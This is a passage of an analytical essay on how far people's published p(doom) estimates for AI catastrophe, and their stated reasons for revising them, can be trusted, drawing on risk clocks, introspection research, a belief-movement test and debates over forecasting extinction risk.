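Journalists sometimes cite two published clocks alongside expert estimates. The older one, the Doomsday Clock, represents how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, resets it each January.

| January | Seconds to midnight |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 |
| 2024 | 90 |
| 2025 | 89 |
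| 2026 | 85 |

These settings seem to fit half of the usual account, since the clock did not move during the government response of 2023 and later moved closer to midnight. In its 2024 statement, the Bulletin welcomed Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration as first steps but considered them tiny. Two years later, it criticized the Trump administration for revoking the order. But the clock also covers nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, so there is no way to tell how much of the four-second move in 2026 was due to AI. The one-second move of 2025 came eight days after the revocation, but the Bulletin also wrote at length about nuclear war that year.

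IMD, a Swiss business school, runs a risk clock for AI alone, the AI Safety Clock. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved to 24 by February 2025 and 20 by September 2025. IMD sets the clock by tracking regulation as well as the abilities and independence of AI systems, so the timing of these moves is weaker support than it appears for the idea that the US turn raised the danger.

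An index of this kind responds to policy by design. Suppose an index gives 70 percent of its weight to what AI can do and 30 percent to the lack of regulation, with each scored from 0 to 100. If a government repeals its AI rules and the second score rises from 50 to 80, the index rises by nine points, even if no AI researcher's p(doom) changes.

The clock's makers may be right that weaker regulation increases the risk, but they assumed this when they chose the inputs, so the clock's movement can't confirm it. Nor is the movement evidence of what researchers believe. If a forecaster has already lowered her estimate of the chance of effective policy because of a repeal, raising her estimate of the chance of catastrophe again when the clock moves would count the same news twice.

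## How far the stated reasons can be trusted

Surveys and risk clocks can't show why anyone's p(doom) changed, so the usual account depends mostly on people's own explanations. A typical one might be "my estimate fell because governments woke up". Anyone can check the fall if both estimates are on record, but the "because" is harder. It could mean that the government response caused the speaker to lower the estimate, or only that the response is a good reason to lower it.

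Suppose a forecaster cheers up because she has changed jobs, and her better mood leads her to lower her probability of AI catastrophe. When someone asks her why she lowered it, she thinks of the Bletchley summit. The summit may still justify a fall of a few points, and readers can judge that argument for themselves. But her case would not be evidence that the summit changed anyone's estimate.

### What people know about their own reasons

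*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people explained their own judgments. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone said it had not.

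Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgments. They pick a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause is both plausible and easy to notice. Government action on AI is both, so people who cite it are more likely to be right. But they might also cite it when it had no effect. In one study, students read an extract from a John Updike novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, though most students who read them said the passages had increased it. Students who hadn't read the passages predicted almost exactly the effect that the readers reported.

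The students' explanations were therefore no better than an outsider's guess. If a stranger would guess that someone's estimate rose in early 2025 because of Trump, hearing the same answer from that person adds little evidence. An unexpected answer is better evidence. Gary Marcus opposed Washington's hands-off approach to AI, but he gave the conduct of Elon Musk's company as his main reason for revising his estimate, which most people probably wouldn't have guessed.

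People can also misjudge how much they rely on someone else's number. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students guessed the average behavior of participants in several studies. Some students first learned how one participant had behaved. This strongly influenced their guesses in some cases and had no effect in others, but the students said every time that they had relied on it moderately. A researcher who settles on 20 percent after hearing a colleague say 20 percent may not know how much the colleague influenced her.

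People can also misremember what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, high school students gave their opinions on busing to integrate schools. A week or two later, they discussed it with a student to whom the researchers had given persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of those who had favored busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked what they had originally thought, and warned that they could check, these students remembered having opposed it all along.

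For this reason, an earlier estimate deserves more trust if someone wrote it down at the time. Noah Smith's 1 percent for the collapse of civilization, for example, is only what he thinks he might have said. The students' mistake also hid their change of opinion from them. Some forecasters may likewise have revised their estimates a great deal in response to politics without noticing, and no collection of stated revisions would include those changes.

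Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, in which case some shoppers were right that another cause mattered more. And the studies don't show that people could never report accurately, for instance with training or if someone interrupted them while they were deciding.

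Later critics objected that the two psychologists never defined the mental processes they meant, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that participants knew something about their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking study, argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper could know that she had compared the fabrics and found the last pair softest, without knowing that its position made it seem softer.

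This distinction seems right, and it helps forecasters. Someone can accurately report that she thought about Biden's order and then lowered her estimate, even if she can't tell whether her mood or her friends made the order seem more important than it was. A written calculation is better still, because readers don't have to rely on the forecaster's memory. The forum author who went from about 3 to 17 percent published his weights, so readers can work out what changed the result, although they still can't see why he chose those weights.

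### A test for changing one's mind too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to check changes of belief without asking for reasons. It compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability, p, with the fall in their uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. A rational forecaster should change her mind only when she is learning something, so her movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty.

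The proof takes one line. If p′ is her next probability and E means the average over everything she might learn, then:

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

Both steps use the rule that the average of a rational forecaster's possible next estimates equals her present one.

For example, someone waiting to see whether two coins both land heads starts at 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, her probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to either 0 or 100 percent after the second toss, a total movement of 0.3125. The first coin is equally likely to land either way, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as her starting uncertainty.

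Now suppose a forecaster's p(doom) goes from 20 to 15 percent after one government's response and then to 25 percent after another's reversal.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0325 | −0.03 |
| 15% to 25% | 0.0100 | −0.0600 | 0.07 |
| Whole path | 0.0125 | −0.0275 | 0.04 |

The fall in uncertainty is negative because she ends up less certain than she began. Her excess movement is 0.0125 − (−0.0275), or 0.04.

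This doesn't show that she was irrational, because the two quantities need to match only on average, and she may have heard good news and then worse news. Below 50 percent, any rise counts as too much movement and any fall as too little, so the result for one short series mostly reflects the direction of the news.

A real test would need many more forecasters. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the movements in all the series add up to at least 3. That would take 240 series like this one, or 1,200 series with a single five-point change each. Forecasters have published far fewer. The series would also have to be largely independent, but most forecasters read the same news.

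One person's estimates could fail the test on their own only if she changed her mind constantly. If she starts at 20 percent, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives at most a 5 percent chance that her total movement will exceed about 2.2. Reaching that total would take around 870 five-point changes, or almost 17 years at one a week. A rational forecaster who starts at 20 percent should expect a total movement of 0.16 by the time the truth is known, which is equivalent to 64 five-point changes. A handful of such revisions in response to politics is therefore not suspicious in itself.

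There is some evidence that forecasters revise their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014, and found that their probabilities moved about 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who overreacted in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal trait. People who publish a p(doom) may well do worse because, unlike these volunteers, they don't get to learn how their question turned out.

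People may also revise their estimates by the wrong amount. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the same is true of p(doom), a vague declaration at a summit would change estimates too much and a startling new model too little. People's revisions would then make political news look more informative than it was. This is a guess, because the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of forecasts.

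The test can't check the reasons people give. A forecaster who ignores all news and never revises her estimate would pass, and so would one who revises by sensible amounts but misidentifies the cause.

### Whether a five-point change means anything

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated method produces these probabilities, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They first made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished it in October 2026. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of AI extinction, they argue, have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgment.

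A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the first forecaster score better.

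They also suspect that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction, and that forecasts therefore largely reflect people's initial views. If they are right, many small revisions may be random variation that people explain afterwards. Paul Christiano gave 50, 66 and 33 percent as an example of how his own answers might vary on successive days. Those changes amount to more than half the movement that a rational forecaster starting at 50 percent should expect before learning the truth.

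Suppose a forecaster's underlying view never changes, but each number she gives varies around it with a standard deviation of five points. Two of her answers will differ by at least five points almost half the time. They will differ by 14 points or more only about one time in twenty. By this standard, Daniel Kokotajlo's fall from 85 to 70 percent in 2023 is just large enough to take seriously. The forum commenter's fall from 30 to 25 percent could easily be noise. (The five-point spread is invented, and people who think carefully about their estimates may be steadier.)

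Rounding can have the same effect. Someone who rounds to the nearest five will report a fall from 25 to 20 percent when her view has only fallen from 23 to 22.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that changes in probability estimates are part of what makes them useful. She says people should update as new evidence arrives, including new legislation and AI benchmarks. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, and the worried person had given it 80 percent. The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to one in a thousand and the worried person's only to 10.2 percent, so the changes show which of them was surprised.

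The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. To be consistent, the skeptic could go to one in 10,000 at most. Hickman's point still holds with this correction, but the mistake shows how easy it is to get such numbers wrong, even in an essay that defends them.

She also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, while commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on February 24. The direction of the changes was clearly useful in that case, but the question was resolved within weeks. Forecasters can't learn from p(doom) questions in the same way.

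A rough number can still show the direction of a change and the reasons for it. The forum commenter's five-point revision is weak evidence, but the accompanying explanation shows that the commenter's view of governments had changed. Direction is more informative when many people revise their estimates. If the estimates varied only at random, rises and falls would be about equally common, and ten people would all report a fall only about once in a thousand times. This assumes that nobody chose which ten estimates to publish.

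Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues for giving probabilities to events that don't repeat, including AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these numbers as measurements of the risk, but not to such forecasts as academic work. When they republished their essay, they said that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. People can still use the numbers to study what forecasters believe and how those beliefs change.

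The 2024 essay also claimed that policies restricting AI are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, asked how anyone could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. The objection is fair, because the uncertainty also applies to claims about a policy's effects.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues instead that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly made in November, could prevent some of those deaths but barely change the estimated probability of extinction. An unchanged estimate therefore doesn't show that a policy was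 useless.

### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

The public record may overrepresent people who changed their minds, because a sharp change makes a better story than a steady opinion. The title of the podcast episode with Smith advertised a tenfold rise, and Marcus put "dramatically" in the title of his post. Both titles used a large change to attract an audience, but they don't show that editors turned away people whose estimates had stayed the same. MIT Technology Review's December 2025 interviews included many people who were as committed as before.

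Selection can still make random variation look like a trend. If 100 forecasters' real views don't change but their answers vary by the five points assumed earlier, about eight will give a second number at least ten points above their first, and another eight will give one at least ten points below. If journalists interview only the eight whose numbers rose, readers will see eight accounts of growing alarm. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, each of the eight may sincerely offer a plausible reason from the recent news.

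Advocates may have motives too. Expressing alarm may help them get attention and donations, and expressing hope lets them tell supporters that their work has paid off. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment among people who work on AI safety, though they give no measurement of this. If they are right, someone whose estimate falls may prefer to give a reason that doesn't cast doubt on the group's technical views, such as the government response of 2023.

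People who work for AI companies could benefit from sounding alarmed, which can advertise how powerful a product is, or from sounding calm, which can help keep regulators away. The Breakthrough Journal essay mentions a suspicion that company leaders want to slow AI development to slow their enormous spending. It doesn't show that they have this motive, and it dismisses such theories as a distraction from the risk itself.

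Staff of government institutes have an incentive to believe that governments can reduce the danger, though some, perhaps including the forum commenter, may have applied for their jobs because they already believed it. Hickman's defense of forecasting also suits her employer, which she discloses, but that doesn't make her argument wrong.

Three participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project credited policy responses for their lower estimates. They were anonymous, so they had less reason to worry about how they sounded, and the researchers had recruited them for being worried about AI, not for having changed their minds. But they had just spent weeks arguing with skeptics, so they could have been mistaken about why their estimates fell.
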